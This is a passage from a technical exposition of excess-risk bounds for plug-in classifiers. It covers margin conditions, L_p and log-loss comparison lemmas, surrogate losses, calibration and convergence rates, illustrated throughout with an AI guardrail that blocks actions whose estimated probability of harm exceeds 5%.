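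The uniform error also includes errors that change no decision. Suppose a guardrail doubles every probability, so that η̂ = 2η. Its estimates are off by as much as 0.1, and the bound becomes 0.2, eight times the largest excess risk possible in the running example. But 2η exceeds 0.05 exactly when η + 0.025 does, so this guardrail makes the same decisions as one whose estimates are all too high by 0.025. Excess risk depends only on decisions, so we can take ε from any estimate that leads to the same decisions. With ε = 0.025, the bound is 0.0125, and the actual excess risk is 0.0031.

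The proof also works when η is not a probability. *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (2017) applies the same lemmas to the choice between two treatments. The plug-in policy estimates the conditional difference in their expected benefit and chooses a treatment by its sign. The cutoff is zero, and excess risk becomes regret, the expected benefit lost relative to the best policy. When the difference has a bounded density near zero, α is 1 and the bound on regret is quadratic in the uniform error.

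### A limit on the average error

One very bad estimate among a million is enough to ruin a uniform bound, so in practice we usually know only an average. For p ≥ 1, the L_p error of an estimate is

r = (E|η̂(X) − η(X)|^p)^(1/p).

The error r is the mean absolute error at p = 1 and the root mean squared error at p = 2. Larger p gives more weight to the largest errors, and r approaches the uniform error as p grows. The case p = 2 matters most for a trained model, because a small excess log loss implies a small mean squared error.

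Audibert and Tsybakov split the wrong decisions into those within a distance t of the cutoff and those farther away, as in the earlier argument for the root mean squared error. They use the margin condition to bound the nearer part.

- Wrong decisions with 0 < Δ ≤ t add at most r · P(0 < Δ ≤ t)^((p−1)/p), by Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy–Schwarz to other values of p. The margin condition bounds this by r · (C₀t^α)^((p−1)/p).
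- Wrong decisions with Δ > t add at most r^p/t^(p−1), because any error larger than t is at most its own p-th power divided by t^(p−1).

The excess risk is therefore at most

r · (C₀t^α)^((p−1)/p) + r^p/t^(p−1)

for every t > 0. The first term grows with t and the second shrinks. For p > 1 and α > 0, setting the derivative to zero shows that the sum is smallest when the first term is p/α times the second, which happens at

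t = (p/α)^(p/((p−1)(p+α))) · C₀^(−1/(p+α)) · r^(p/(p+α)).

Substituting this t gives

excess risk ≤ K · r^(p(1+α)/(p+α)), with K = ((p+α)/p) · (p/α)^(α/(p+α)) · C₀^((p−1)/(p+α)).

A split at the same order of distance bounds the disagreement mass, apart from ties, by a constant times r^(pα/(p+α)).

In the running example with a root mean squared error of 0.005, the best t is 0.017. The near cases then add at most 0.0029 to the excess risk and the far ones at most 0.0015, for a total of 0.0044. Without a margin condition the bound is 0.005, so the lemma improves on it by only 12%.

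The table lists the power to which the error enters the bound on excess risk.

| Margin exponent α | Mean absolute error (p = 1) | Root mean squared error (p = 2) | p = 4 | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.71 | 2.67 | 6 |
| hard margin | 1 | 2 | 4 | excess risk is zero once ε < t₀ |

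At α = 1, reducing the error tenfold lowers the bound by a factor of 100 for uniform error, 22 for root mean squared error, and 10 for mean absolute error. In the column for p = 1, the exponent is 1 for every α, even with a hard margin. For this p, the lemma's bound is weaker than the margin-free bound, since its constant at α = 1 is 2 instead of 1.

The case p = 2 has a use outside classification. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, study how to identify underperforming schools from noisy estimates of each school's effect on test scores. Their lemma covers α = 1, with the cutoff subtracted from both the effects and the estimates so that the new cutoff is zero. The constant in their bound is the same as K above, apart from a factor of 2 that comes from how they count losses. They call the margin condition mild because it requires only that the histogram of true effects stay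 bounded near the cutoff.

Shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average, cut their estimated mean squared error by 24% for elementary schools and 55% for middle schools in one North Carolina district. If the margin constant stays the same, the bound on the loss from misclassified schools falls by 17% and 41%. Hull and Kolesár conclude that good performance in mean squared error is enough whether the goal is estimation or classification. This is safe as a guarantee, but a smaller upper bound doesn't mean the decisions improve by the same amount, or at all.

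### The worst arrangement of a given error

To understand the exponents, suppose we choose the errors to maximize the excess risk within a fixed error budget. To make the rule decide a case at distance s from the cutoff wrongly, we have to move its estimate by s, to the cutoff or just past it. Weighted by the probability of the case, this adds s to the excess risk and uses s of a budget for absolute error, or s² of a budget for squared error.

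When only the mean absolute error is limited, a unit of error can cause the same excess risk at any distance from the cutoff. The margin condition restricts only how those distances are distributed, so it can't help. In the earlier population, for example, every action has η = 0.06, which is a hard margin at a cutoff of 0.05. A mean absolute error of 0.005 is still enough to lower half of the estimates to 0.05, and the excess risk is then also 0.005.

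Misclassifying a case whose true probability is at distance s from the cutoff takes a squared error of at least s² and adds s to the excess risk, so each unit of squared error produces at most 1/s of excess risk. This ratio is largest near the cutoff, where the margin condition limits the share of cases. For a fixed total squared error, the excess risk is therefore largest when the classifier misclassifies the cases within some distance τ of the cutoff and none beyond it, with τ determined by the total.

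To check that no other plan with the same budget does better, let N be the set of cases within τ of the cutoff, and let W be the set of cases that an arbitrary plan with that budget decides wrongly.

1. Cases in W but not in N have Δ > τ, so each adds less than Δ²/τ to the excess risk.
2. Cases in N but not in W have Δ ≤ τ, so leaving each of them out gives up at least Δ²/τ.
3. Going from N to W therefore changes the excess risk by at most 1/τ times the change in squared error, and that change is zero or negative.

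Now suppose that the share of cases within s of the cutoff is exactly C₀s^α for all s up to τ. The distances then have density C₀αs^(α−1), and working outwards to τ gives

squared error = ∫₀^τ s² · C₀αs^(α−1) ds = C₀ατ^(2+α)/(2+α),

excess risk = ∫₀^τ s · C₀αs^(α−1) ds = C₀ατ^(1+α)/(1+α).

If the squared error equals r², then τ is proportional to r^(2/(2+α)), and the excess risk is proportional to r^(2(1+α)/(2+α)). This is the lemma's exponent at p = 2, so no larger exponent can hold for every estimate. The same calculation with s^p in place of s² gives the lemma's exponent for all other p.

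In the running example, these formulas give a squared error of 20τ³/3 and an excess risk of 10τ². The table shows the largest excess risk that an error of 0.005 can cause.

| The 0.005 is a limit on | Actions decided wrongly in the worst case | Share of all actions | Worst excess risk | Bound from the proofs above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform error | η from 0.045 to 0.055 | 10% | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |
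| root mean squared error | η from 0.034 to 0.066 | 31% | 0.0024 | 0.0044 |
| mean absolute error | for example, η from 0.028 to 0.072 | 45% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

In this example, a perfect guardrail saves 0.0125 per action compared with no guardrail. An estimator with a uniform error of 0.005 keeps at least 98% of that saving. The guarantee drops to about 81% if 0.005 is instead the root mean squared error, and to 60% if it is the mean absolute error.

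For p = 2, the lemma has the right exponent but a loose constant, which a shorter argument improves. Let R be the excess risk and q the disagreement mass without ties. Cauchy–Schwarz gives R ≤ r√q, and the equivalent form of the margin condition gives q ≤ √(40R) in the running example. Combining these and solving for R gives R ≤ 40^(1/3) · r^(4/3), which is 0.0029 at r = 0.005. The best possible bound at the same r that uses only α = 1 and C₀ = 20 is 0.0026. A population reaches this bound if it has no actions within 0.0072 of the cutoff, 14% of its actions at exactly that distance, and the same spread as the running example beyond that distance.

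### Errors that have nothing to do with the cutoff

The worst case requires an estimator that is wrong about borderline actions and right about all the others. Suppose the size and direction of the errors are unrelated to η. In the running example, an error of e causes wrong decisions for actions with η between c − e and c if e is positive, or between c and c + |e| if e is negative. Those actions add 10 · e²/2 = 5e² to the excess risk. Averaging over the errors gives an excess risk of exactly 5r², as long as no error exceeds 0.05 in absolute value. At r = 0.005 this is 0.000125, about a nineteenth of the worst case for the same root mean squared error. The excess risk is quadratic in r, whereas the lemma's bound has power 4/3.

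Audibert and Tsybakov make a related point when they call the L_p lemma "not the right tool" for finding how fast plug-in classifiers improve. The lemma must hold for every estimate, including ones whose errors gather at the cutoff. For several standard estimators, large errors in any given case become exponentially rare as the sample grows, and an argument that uses this gives faster rates.

Errors can be concentrated near the cutoff for ordinary reasons, though. Suppose a guardrail reports risk on a coarse scale and rates every action with η between 0.035 and 0.065 at 5%, while its other estimates are exact. Its root mean squared error is 0.0047. It allows all the actions in that band, and the half that it should block add 0.0011 to the excess risk. Errors unrelated to η with the same root mean squared error would add a tenth as much. A guarantee based only on the mean squared error has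 to cover both cases, so a better one requires examining the errors close to the cutoff separately.

### Mostly small errors with rare large ones

Many estimators are accurate on nearly all cases and badly wrong on a few. Neither lemma suits them, because the uniform error is huge and the few large errors dominate the mean square. Suppose that the error exceeds δ with probability at most q. Then

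excess risk ≤ C₀δ^(1+α) + q · max(c, 1 − c).

The first term covers wrong decisions within δ of the cutoff, by the same argument as for the uniform error. A wrong decision further away needs an error larger than δ, which has probability at most q. Since no case is further from the cutoff than max(c, 1 − c), these decisions add at most q · max(c, 1 − c) to the excess risk. Kohler and Krzyżak (2006) start from this bound at c = 1/2 in *On the rate of convergence of local averaging plug-in classification rules*, which analyzes classifiers that average the outcomes of similar cases. They assume only the weak margin condition, which is enough for the first term. With a hard margin and δ = t₀, the first term vanishes and the excess risk is at most q · max(c, 1 − c). This extends another lemma of Audibert and Tsybakov to any cutoff.

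Suppose a population has α = 1 and C₀ = 20, the cutoff is 0.05, and a guardrail's estimates are within 0.005 of the true probability for 99% of actions and arbitrary for the other 1%. The bound on excess risk is 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.01, and nearly all of it comes from the 1%. If the errors on that 1% were as large as 0.95, the root mean squared error would be 0.095, and the margin-free bound would be nearly ten times as large as this one.

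When the cutoff is low, large underestimates can add much more excess risk than large overestimates. A missed harm can add up to 1 − c to the excess risk, and a needless block at most c. If q₁ is the probability of an underestimate by more than δ and q₂ the probability of an overestimate by more than δ, the second term becomes (1 − c)q₁ + cq₂. With a cutoff of 0.05, a 1% chance of a large underestimate adds up to 0.0095, and a 1% chance of a large overestimate adds at most 0.0005. Knowing the range of η can tighten the bound further. In the running example, η is never more than 0.05 from the cutoff, so large errors on 1% of actions add at most 0.0005 in either direction.

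The bound holds for every δ, so we can use whichever δ gives the smallest total. But using it requires knowing directly how often large errors occur. If we know only the root mean squared error r, we can only bound q by r²/δ², and the best δ then gives an excess risk of order r^(2(1+α)/(3+α)). At α = 1 the exponent is 1, which is no better than having no margin condition. The bound is weak because it treats every error larger than δ as if it added the largest possible amount to the excess risk. Audibert and Tsybakov replace the second term with E[ |η̂ − η| · 1{|η̂ − η| > δ} ], which counts each large error at its actual size.

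### An error in the cutoff

The lemmas assume that the rule uses the right cutoff c. Suppose it uses ĉ instead, perhaps because someone misjudged the costs. The rule blocks x when η̂(x) > ĉ, which is the same as

η̂(x) + (c − ĉ) > c.

So a rule with the wrong cutoff makes the same decisions as a rule with the right cutoff and estimates shifted by c − ĉ. The shifted estimates have a uniform error of at most ε + |ĉ − c|, and therefore

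excess risk ≤ C₀ · (ε + |ĉ − c|)^(1+α).

For the L_p lemma, we replace r with r + |ĉ − c| in the same way. The constants C₀ and α are those at the true cutoff c, regardless of how the population is distributed near ĉ.

For example, suppose an operator of the running example's guardrail sets the cutoff at 0.05 because a harm seems 19 times as bad as a needless block, but the true ratio is 24. The right cutoff is then 0.04. Even with perfect estimates, the rule allows every action with η between 0.04 and 0.05, and the excess risk is 0.0005. If the estimates are also too low by 0.005, the rule allows actions up to 0.055 and the excess risk rises to 0.0011. This is more than the sum of the excess risks from each error alone, which is about 0.0006 (0.0005 from the cutoff and 0.000125 from the estimates).

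The two errors can also cancel. If every estimate is 0.01 too high, a cutoff of 0.06 gives the same decisions as perfect estimates with a cutoff of 0.05. An operator who tunes the cutoff on observed outcomes will correct a constant bias like this without needing to know about it. But one can then no longer infer the cost ratio from the tuned cutoff, and the cutoff will be wrong for a new model with a different bias.

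Sometimes the cutoff varies from case to case because the rule estimates the value of each option separately. Fang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, study such a rule for choosing between two medical treatments. It estimates the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, scores each distribution by a criterion such as the average over the worst outcomes, and picks the treatment with the higher score. If every estimated score is within e of its true value, the estimated difference between two scores can be off by up to 2e, and they prove that the regret is at most 2e. If the true difference satisfies a margin condition at zero, the uniform-error lemma bounds the regret by C₀(2e)^(1+α).

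Errors in the estimated distributions cause errors in the scores, and some criteria magnify them. Fang and colleagues assume that a distribution error of size d causes a score error of at most a constant times d^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the criterion. The regret is then of order d^(ρ(1+α)). With ρ = 1/2 and α = 1, the regret is of order d, the same as with ρ = 1 and no margin condition.

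In other settings the best cutoff depends on the population, so it has to be estimated from data. Yan, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics*, consider performance measures that are not averages of a loss per case. One is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of blocked actions that are harmful and the share of harmful actions that the rule blocks. For a broad class of such measures, the best rule still compares η with a cutoff, but the cutoff depends on the rule's error rates, which depend on the cutoff. For the F1 score, the best cutoff is half the highest F1 score that any rule can achieve. In the running example, the highest F1 score is about 0.146, so the cutoff is about 0.073.

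Yan and colleagues estimate η on one part of the sample and search for the cutoff on the other. They can search by repeated halving if the performance measure, as a function of the cutoff, has a single peak and no flat stretches. Their bound on the loss in performance depends on the error in η̂, the error in the estimated cutoff, and a margin condition at the true cutoff, as one would expect from the inequality above.

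Ties at the cutoff are harmless under an expected cost but can matter for these measures. Yan and colleagues give an example where η is 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51 for a quarter, a half and a quarter of the cases, and the measure is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The best cutoff is 1/2, which is the value of η for half of the cases. Flagging only the middle group scores 0.5, and so does flagging only the two outer groups, but no rule that flags everything above some value of η scores more than about 0.38. They avoid the problem in their theorem by assuming that no probability lies exactly at the cutoff, an assumption that the comparison lemmas for expected cost do not need.

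## From small training loss to wrong decisions

Developers usually train a predictor to lower its average log loss or squared loss on examples with known outcomes, and only then choose the cutoff for decisions. The comparison lemmas assume a bound on the estimation error, so a guarantee for such a predictor must first show that a small loss implies a small estimation error.

### What excess loss measures

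The squared loss of an estimate is (Y − η̂)². The log loss is −ln η̂ if harm follows and −ln(1 − η̂) if it does not. Both losses have their lowest expected value at η̂ = η, but even there the expected loss is above zero because outcomes are random. Only the excess over the loss of the true probabilities measures the estimator's errors.

For squared loss, the excess is the mean squared error of η̂, by the decomposition that Györfi uses. For log loss, take an action with true probability η. Its expected loss is −η ln η̂ − (1 − η) ln(1 − η̂), and subtracting the same expression with η̂ = η leaves

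KL(η‖η̂) = η ln(η/η̂) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η)/(1 − η̂)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The excess log loss δ is its average over all actions, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

In the running example, even the true probabilities have a log loss of 0.1884. A predictor that answers 0.05 for every action has a log loss of 0.1985, so learning about individual actions can reduce the loss by at most 0.0101 nats. A predictor with δ = 0.0001 achieves 99% of that reduction. In practice, nobody knows the log loss of the true probabilities, so testers can measure how much better one predictor is than another, but they can't calculate δ from a test score.

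Pinsker's inequality turns δ into an estimation error. For two probabilities, it gives KL(η‖η̂) ≥ 2(η̂ − η)², so the mean squared error is at most δ/2. Putting this into the L₂ lemma gives

excess risk ≤ K · (δ/2)^((1+α)/(2+α)),

with the same K as before. The power is 1/2 with no margin condition, 2/3 at α = 1 and 3/4 at α = 2, and it approaches 1 as α grows. With a hard margin t₀, each wrongly decided case has a squared error of at least t₀ times its excess cost, so the excess risk is at most δ/(2t₀).

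These guarantees are weak at δ = 0.0001. The root mean squared error can be as large as 0.0071, which is also the margin-free bound on excess risk. The lemma lowers that bound only to 0.0070, while the shorter argument through the disagreement mass lowers it to 0.0046. In the running example, the worst arrangement of errors gets every action between 0.030 and 0.070 wrong, for an excess risk of 0.0038. A predictor that has learned 99% of what there is to learn could therefore still lose 31% of what a perfect guardrail saves.

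### Every cutoff at once

Most of that pessimism comes from Pinsker's inequality, which has to hold for every pair of probabilities but is close to exact only for pairs near 1/2. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Proper Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) gives a formula that shows what happens away from 1/2. The paper is about proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability. Log loss, squared loss and the decision cost at any fixed cutoff are all proper.

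They show that every proper loss is a weighted sum of the decision costs at all possible cutoffs t, with a weight function w(t) that depends on the loss. The excess loss at a case is therefore

∫ |η − t| · w(t) dt, taken over the t between η and η̂.

If t lies between η and η̂, a plug-in rule with cutoff t decides the case wrongly and loses |η − t|. Otherwise it decides correctly and loses nothing. Integrating this loss over t gives the excess squared loss when the weight is 2, and the excess log loss when the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)).

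So the mean squared error is twice the plug-in rule's average excess risk over all cutoffs between 0 and 1. For example, the estimator that adds 0.01 to every probability has an excess risk of 0.0005 at every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1, falling to zero just outside that range. Its average excess risk over all cutoffs is 0.00005, which is half its mean squared error of 0.0001.

Pinsker's inequality also follows, because the weight 1/(t(1 − t)) is at least 4, and 4 times the integral of |η − t| from η to η̂ is 2(η̂ − η)². The weight equals 4 only at t = 1/2. At t = 0.05 it is about 21, so log loss penalises an error that crosses a cutoff of 0.05 about five times as heavily as Pinsker's inequality does. Squared loss has no such advantage because its weight is constant.

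*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) also derives the best possible inequality of Pinsker's type, but this doesn't help with small errors near a low cutoff. Any inequality that uses only the distance between two probabilities must hold for pairs around 1/2, and Pinsker's constant can't be improved for close pairs there. A better bound has to use the location of the cutoff.

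### A sharper bound at low cutoffs

As with squared error, the cheapest way to get a case at distance s wrong is to move its estimate just to the cutoff. The excess log loss is then KL(c + s‖c) or KL(c − s‖c), depending on the side. For small s, both are about

s² / (2c(1 − c)).

At c = 0.05 this is 10.5s², compared with 2s² under Pinsker's inequality.

The worst arrangement for a given δ again takes the cases nearest the cutoff first, because the excess risk per nat, s/KL, falls as s grows. With the approximation, the budget in the running example is

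δ = 20 ∫₀^τ s²/0.095 ds = 70.2τ³.

At δ = 0.0001 this gives τ = 0.0113 and an excess risk of 10τ² = 0.0013. The exact divergences give the same excess risk to two digits, with the predictor deciding wrongly on every action between about 0.040 and 0.062. Pinsker's inequality therefore overstates the worst-case excess risk by a factor of three. A predictor with this δ keeps at least about 90% of the guardrail's saving.

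The interval isn't centred on 0.05 because the two kinds of mistake increase log loss by different amounts. Rating an action with η = 0.06 at the cutoff adds 0.00099 nats, while rating one with η = 0.04 just above it adds 0.00113, though the excess risk is 0.01 in both cases. At a low cutoff, the same increase in log loss therefore allows slightly more excess risk from missed harms than from needless blocks.

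The same example shows a small error in the main theorem of Reid and Williamson. The theorem bounds the excess loss from below by the larger of the two divergences, but the missed harm at η = 0.06 has a smaller excess loss than that. Their proof handles each side of the cutoff separately, so if we don't know which side the case is on, it guarantees only the smaller divergence as a lower bound. For log loss with a cutoff of 1/2, the two divergences are equal and the error makes no difference.

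Lowering the cutoff c reduces the worst-case excess risk by less than the heavier penalty on errors would alone, because it also tends to put more cases close to the cutoff. In logistic regression with a fixed density of scores at the point where the probability crosses c, the margin constant C₀ is proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)). The worst excess risk at α = 1 is proportional to C₀^(1/3) · (c(1 − c)δ)^(2/3), so it varies as the cube root of c(1 − c). Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore multiplies the worst case by 0.57, compared with 0.33 if C₀ stayed fixed.

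Even the sharper figure applies to errors concentrated at the cutoff. Suppose instead a predictor's estimates are all about 6% too high, so that it rates an action with η = 0.05 at 0.053. This predictor also has δ = 0.0001, but it blocks needlessly only when η is between 0.047 and 0.05, and its excess risk is 0.00004, a thirtieth of the worst case.

### Rare, large errors

A small excess loss can also come from large errors on a few cases. Suppose we add a few actions that are certain to do harm to the running example's population, and the predictor rates each at exactly 0.05, so the guardrail allows them. Each adds KL(1‖c) = ln(1/c) = ln 20 = 3.0 nats of excess log loss. With an average excess log loss of 0.0001, such actions can therefore make up at most 0.0001/3.0 of the population, or about 33 per million actions.

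The table gives the corresponding limits for missed harms with other true probabilities, assuming that cases of one kind account for the entire 0.0001 nats.

| True probability of harm | Cost of rating it at 0.05, in nats | Most such cases per million | Excess risk they add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.00099 | 100,800 | 0.0010 |
| 0.10 | 0.021 | 4,840 | 0.00024 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 715 | 0.00011 |
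| 0.50 | 0.83 | 120 | 0.00005 |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 33 | 0.00003 |

Using the budget on actions that are certain to cause harm adds the least excess risk. These harms are also few compared with those the optimal rule accepts. Because that rule allows every action with a risk of up to 5%, about 12,500 of every million actions it allows in the running example turn out harmful.

This comparison, like a single cutoff, assumes that all harms are equally bad. If the 33 certain harms were each 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, they would add 0.003 to the excess risk, more than twice the most that errors near the cutoff can add. An operator who expects harms to differ this much can't rely on an average loss, and would also want a much lower cutoff for actions that could cause the worst harms.

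Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the predictor rates a certain harm at 0.001 instead of 0.05, the loss rises to 6.9 nats, and the same excess loss allows only 14 such harms per million actions. Rating a certain harm at zero gives infinite loss, so a predictor with finite log loss cannot do this on any positive share of actions. Squared loss is at most 1 per case. An excess squared loss of 0.0001 allows 111 certain harms per million actions at a rating of 0.05, and still allows 100 at a rating of zero.

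All these limits apply to the loss over the whole population, but the loss measured on a test set can miss rare cases entirely. If 33 actions in a million are certain to cause harm but have low ratings, a test set of 10,000 actions contains none of them about 72% of the time.

### Surrogate losses and scores

A surrogate loss replaces decision cost during training. Minimizing decision cost directly is usually computationally intractable, because the cost jumps when an estimate crosses the cutoff and is flat everywhere else. The theory of surrogate losses studies how tightly a small excess surrogate loss limits the excess decision cost.

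Much of it concerns classifiers that output a score instead of a probability and predict harm when the score is positive. With y = +1 for harm and y = −1 for no harm, a margin loss is a function φ(y · score) that is small when the score has the right sign and is far from zero. (The margin here is the product y · score, and is unrelated to the margin condition.) Logistic regression uses φ(v) = ln(1 + e^(−v)), which is log loss written in terms of a score. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(1 − v, 0).

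*Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) bounds the excess error of plug-in threshold classifiers in two steps.

1. If φ is convex and the score has the wrong sign, moving the score to zero doesn't increase the expected loss. The cheapest wrong score is therefore zero, just as the cheapest wrong estimate above was the cutoff.
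2. If the excess loss of a zero score is at least a constant times |η − 1/2|^s, then averaging over cases bounds the excess error by a constant times the excess loss to the power 1/s.

For logistic regression, s = 2, and the bound in the units used here is √(δ/2), which Pinsker's inequality also gives without a margin condition. For the hinge loss, s = 1, so the excess error is at most a constant times the excess loss.

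Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, extend this to any nonnegative φ. They construct a function ψ from φ such that ψ(excess error) is at most the excess loss, and prove that no better function exists without assumptions about the population. A small excess loss guarantees good decisions exactly when φ is classification-calibrated, meaning that whenever η ≠ 1/2, the best score of the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score overall. For log loss, ψ is quadratic near zero, so the square root in the bound can't be improved without a condition such as the margin condition. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a refined version for low noise. Audibert and Tsybakov note that their own L₂ lemma follows from it.

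The linear bound favours the hinge loss, but it applies only at a cutoff of 1/2. Zhang calculated that the score minimising the expected hinge loss is +1 when η is above 1/2 and −1 when it is below. In the running example that score is −1 for every action, so a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.05 cannot use it. Weighting harmful examples more heavily in training would move the switch to 0.05, but the score would then work only at that cutoff. Log loss has a slower guarantee, but it yields an estimate that works at any cutoff.

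According to *Composite Binary Losses* (2009), earlier work on surrogates concentrated on margin losses, which necessarily treat false positives and false negatives alike. Zhang adopts this symmetry for clarity and notes that unequal penalties need a more general formulation. Proper losses provide one, and Reid and Williamson show that their own bounds include those of Bartlett and colleagues in the two symmetric examples they check.

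Some proper losses are not useful for estimating probabilities. For example, the decision cost at a fixed cutoff is proper, but any estimate on the correct side of the cutoff minimises it. A strictly proper loss has the true probability as its only minimiser. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) proves that, for any number of outcomes, strict properness is necessary and sufficient for the estimate to approach the true probabilities whenever the excess loss goes to zero.

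### When no model in the class is exact

The bounds so far measure excess loss against the true probabilities, so they hold for any predictor. But training only brings a predictor close to the best one in its model class, such as linear models or neural networks of a given size. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) object in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* that the classical guarantees describe what happens in the limit when a learner can choose among all functions, and give little information about a restricted class.

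Suppose that a class contains only two predictors for the running example.

- Predictor A rates every action with η between 0.039 and 0.061 at 0.05 and is exact elsewhere. Its excess log loss is about 0.0001 and its excess risk is 0.0006.
- Predictor B outputs 0.025 + η/2 for every action. Its excess log loss is about 0.003, but it puts every action on the correct side of the cutoff, so its excess risk is zero.

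Training on log loss picks A, and more data makes that choice more certain. The earlier bounds hold for both predictors, but A makes worse decisions despite its lower loss.

Bounds for a restricted class H, which their inventors call H-consistency bounds, have the form

(excess cost within H) + M₂ ≤ Γ((excess loss within H) + M₁).

Here Γ is an increasing function, which is a square root for log loss. Both excesses are measured against the best member of H. M₁ and M₂ are the "minimizability gaps" for the training loss and the decision cost. Each gap is the lowest average loss that a single member of H can reach, minus the average loss if we could pick the best member separately for each case. More data can't shrink the gaps, because they depend only on H and the population.

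The gaps are easy to compute for the class of constant predictors. In the running example, the best constant is 0.05, with a log loss of 0.1985. Choosing a separate constant for each action, equal to its true probability, would lower the log loss to 0.1884, so M₁ is 0.0101. M₂ is 0.0125, the excess risk of treating every action alike. A perfectly trained constant therefore has zero excess loss within its class but achieves none of the risk reduction a guardrail could provide. Both gaps are zero if the class contains the true probabilities.

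Mao and colleagues sharpen such bounds under the margin condition, and Mohri and Zhong do so under their weaker condition on the model margin. In the notation used here, both get the power (1 + α)/(2 + α) for log loss, the same as in the bound through Pinsker's inequality. Mohri and Zhong first prove a version without a margin condition, in which the excess cost is at most the square root of the product of the disagreement mass and the surrogate term. A predictor that rarely disagrees with the optimal rule therefore gets a better guarantee from the same loss.

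To get the improved power, Mohri and Zhong assume that the best rule in the class makes no more errors than the optimal rule. This assumption is strong for a simple class and plausible for a large neural network, but hard to check in either case. They also count all mistakes equally, so a cutoff of 0.05 would need a separate proof.

### Calibration and accuracy

A score is calibrated if, for every value v, a fraction v of the actions that receive score v turn out to be harmful. Weather forecasters aim for the same property, so that it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy and unrelated to the "classification-calibrated" losses above.

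Predictor A is perfectly calibrated. The actions it rates at 0.05 have true probabilities of harm spread evenly between 0.039 and 0.061, so 5% of them are harmful. Since the cutoff is also 0.05, the guardrail allows them all, including the half it should block. Predictor B is badly calibrated, because an action it rates at 0.03 is harmful only 1% of the time, but it makes no wrong decisions at this cutoff.

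The excess log loss splits into two parts that make the difference exact. Let m(v) be the average of η over the actions with score v. Then

δ = E[KL(m(η̂)‖η̂)] + E[KL(η‖m(η̂))].

The first part is the calibration error, which is zero when every score equals the average of its group. The second is the loss from pooling, which arises when actions with different probabilities share a score. Squared loss splits the same way, with squared differences in place of divergences. Predictor A's excess comes entirely from pooling, while predictor B's is all calibration error, because each of B's scores belongs to a single value of η.

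A developer can remove the first part by recalibrating, which replaces each score with the share of harmful outcomes observed at that score. After perfect recalibration, the plug-in rule is the best rule that uses only the score, at every cutoff, because it compares each group's average probability with the cutoff. Recalibration turns predictor B into the exact probabilities. It leaves predictor A and the constant predictor 0.05 unchanged because both are already calibrated, even though the constant predictor lets every action through.

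The excess risk that remains after recalibration comes only from groups that contain actions with η on both sides of the cutoff c. The excess risk per action is the average of max(η − c, 0) in a group with a score at or below c, and the average of max(c − η, 0) in a group with a score above c. With c = 0.05, pooling actions with η between 0.07 and 0.09 increases log loss but changes no decisions, while pooling actions with η on both sides of 0.05 does change decisions. The usual calibration check, which compares scores with outcome rates, passes in both cases.

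Testers can look for harmful pooling by taking the actions with scores near the cutoff, splitting them by another feature, such as the tool an agent is calling, and comparing the harm rates of the parts. Different rates prove that the group mixes different probabilities of harm, but equal rates don't rule this out, since the chosen feature may not separate them.

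## How fast excess risk falls with more data

The comparison lemmas take the size of the estimation error as given. For a trained estimator, that size depends on the number n of labelled examples, which here are past actions with known outcomes. A learning rate describes how the excess risk shrinks as n grows, usually as a power such as n^(−1/2). Statisticians call a rate fast if the excess risk shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), and super-fast if it shrinks faster than 1/n. These rates describe the excess risk averaged over random draws of the training sample.

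Substituting the known rates for the mean squared error into the L₂ lemma gives a valid but pessimistic convergence rate for the excess risk. Audibert and Tsybakov get a faster rate by using the fact that large errors in the estimated probability are exponentially unlikely for any given case.

### Summing over shells

Suppose that for every case x and every s > 0,

P(|η̂(x) − η(x)| ≥ s) ≤ C₁ exp(−C₂ a_n s²),

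where the probability is over training samples. The number a_n grows with n and plays the role of the number of examples behind each estimate. If η̂(x) averages m independent outcomes and is right in expectation, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives this with a_n = m and C₁ = C₂ = 2.

The proof sorts cases by their distance Δ = |η(X) − c| from the cutoff.

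1. The core holds the cases with 0 < Δ ≤ t. Even if the rule gets all of them wrong, they add at most t · C₀t^α to the excess risk.
2. Shell j, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, holds the cases with Δ between 2^(j−1)t and 2^j t, so each shell reaches twice as far as the one before.
3. A wrong decision in shell j costs at most 2^j t and needs an error of at least 2^(j−1)t, which has probability at most C₁ exp(−C₂ a_n 4^(j−1) t²). By the margin condition, the shell's share of cases is at most C₀(2^j t)^α.
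4. With t = a_n^(−1/2), a_n drops out of the exponential, and adding everything up gives

excess risk ≤ C₀ · a_n^(−(1+α)/2) · [1 + C₁ Σ 2^(j(1+α)) exp(−C₂ 4^(j−1))], summing over j ≥ 1.

The bracket is a finite constant, because the exponential shrinks much faster than the power of 2 grows. The excess risk is therefore at most a constant times a_n^(−(1+α)/2). Since the typical error is of order a_n^(−1/2), this bound is of the order of the typical error raised to the power 1+α. The uniform-error lemma gives the same power, but here no uniform bound on the error holds.

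In the running example, let each estimate average 10,000 outcomes, so that t = 0.01.

| Distance from the cutoff | Largest share the margin condition allows | Largest chance of a wrong decision | Most it adds to excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
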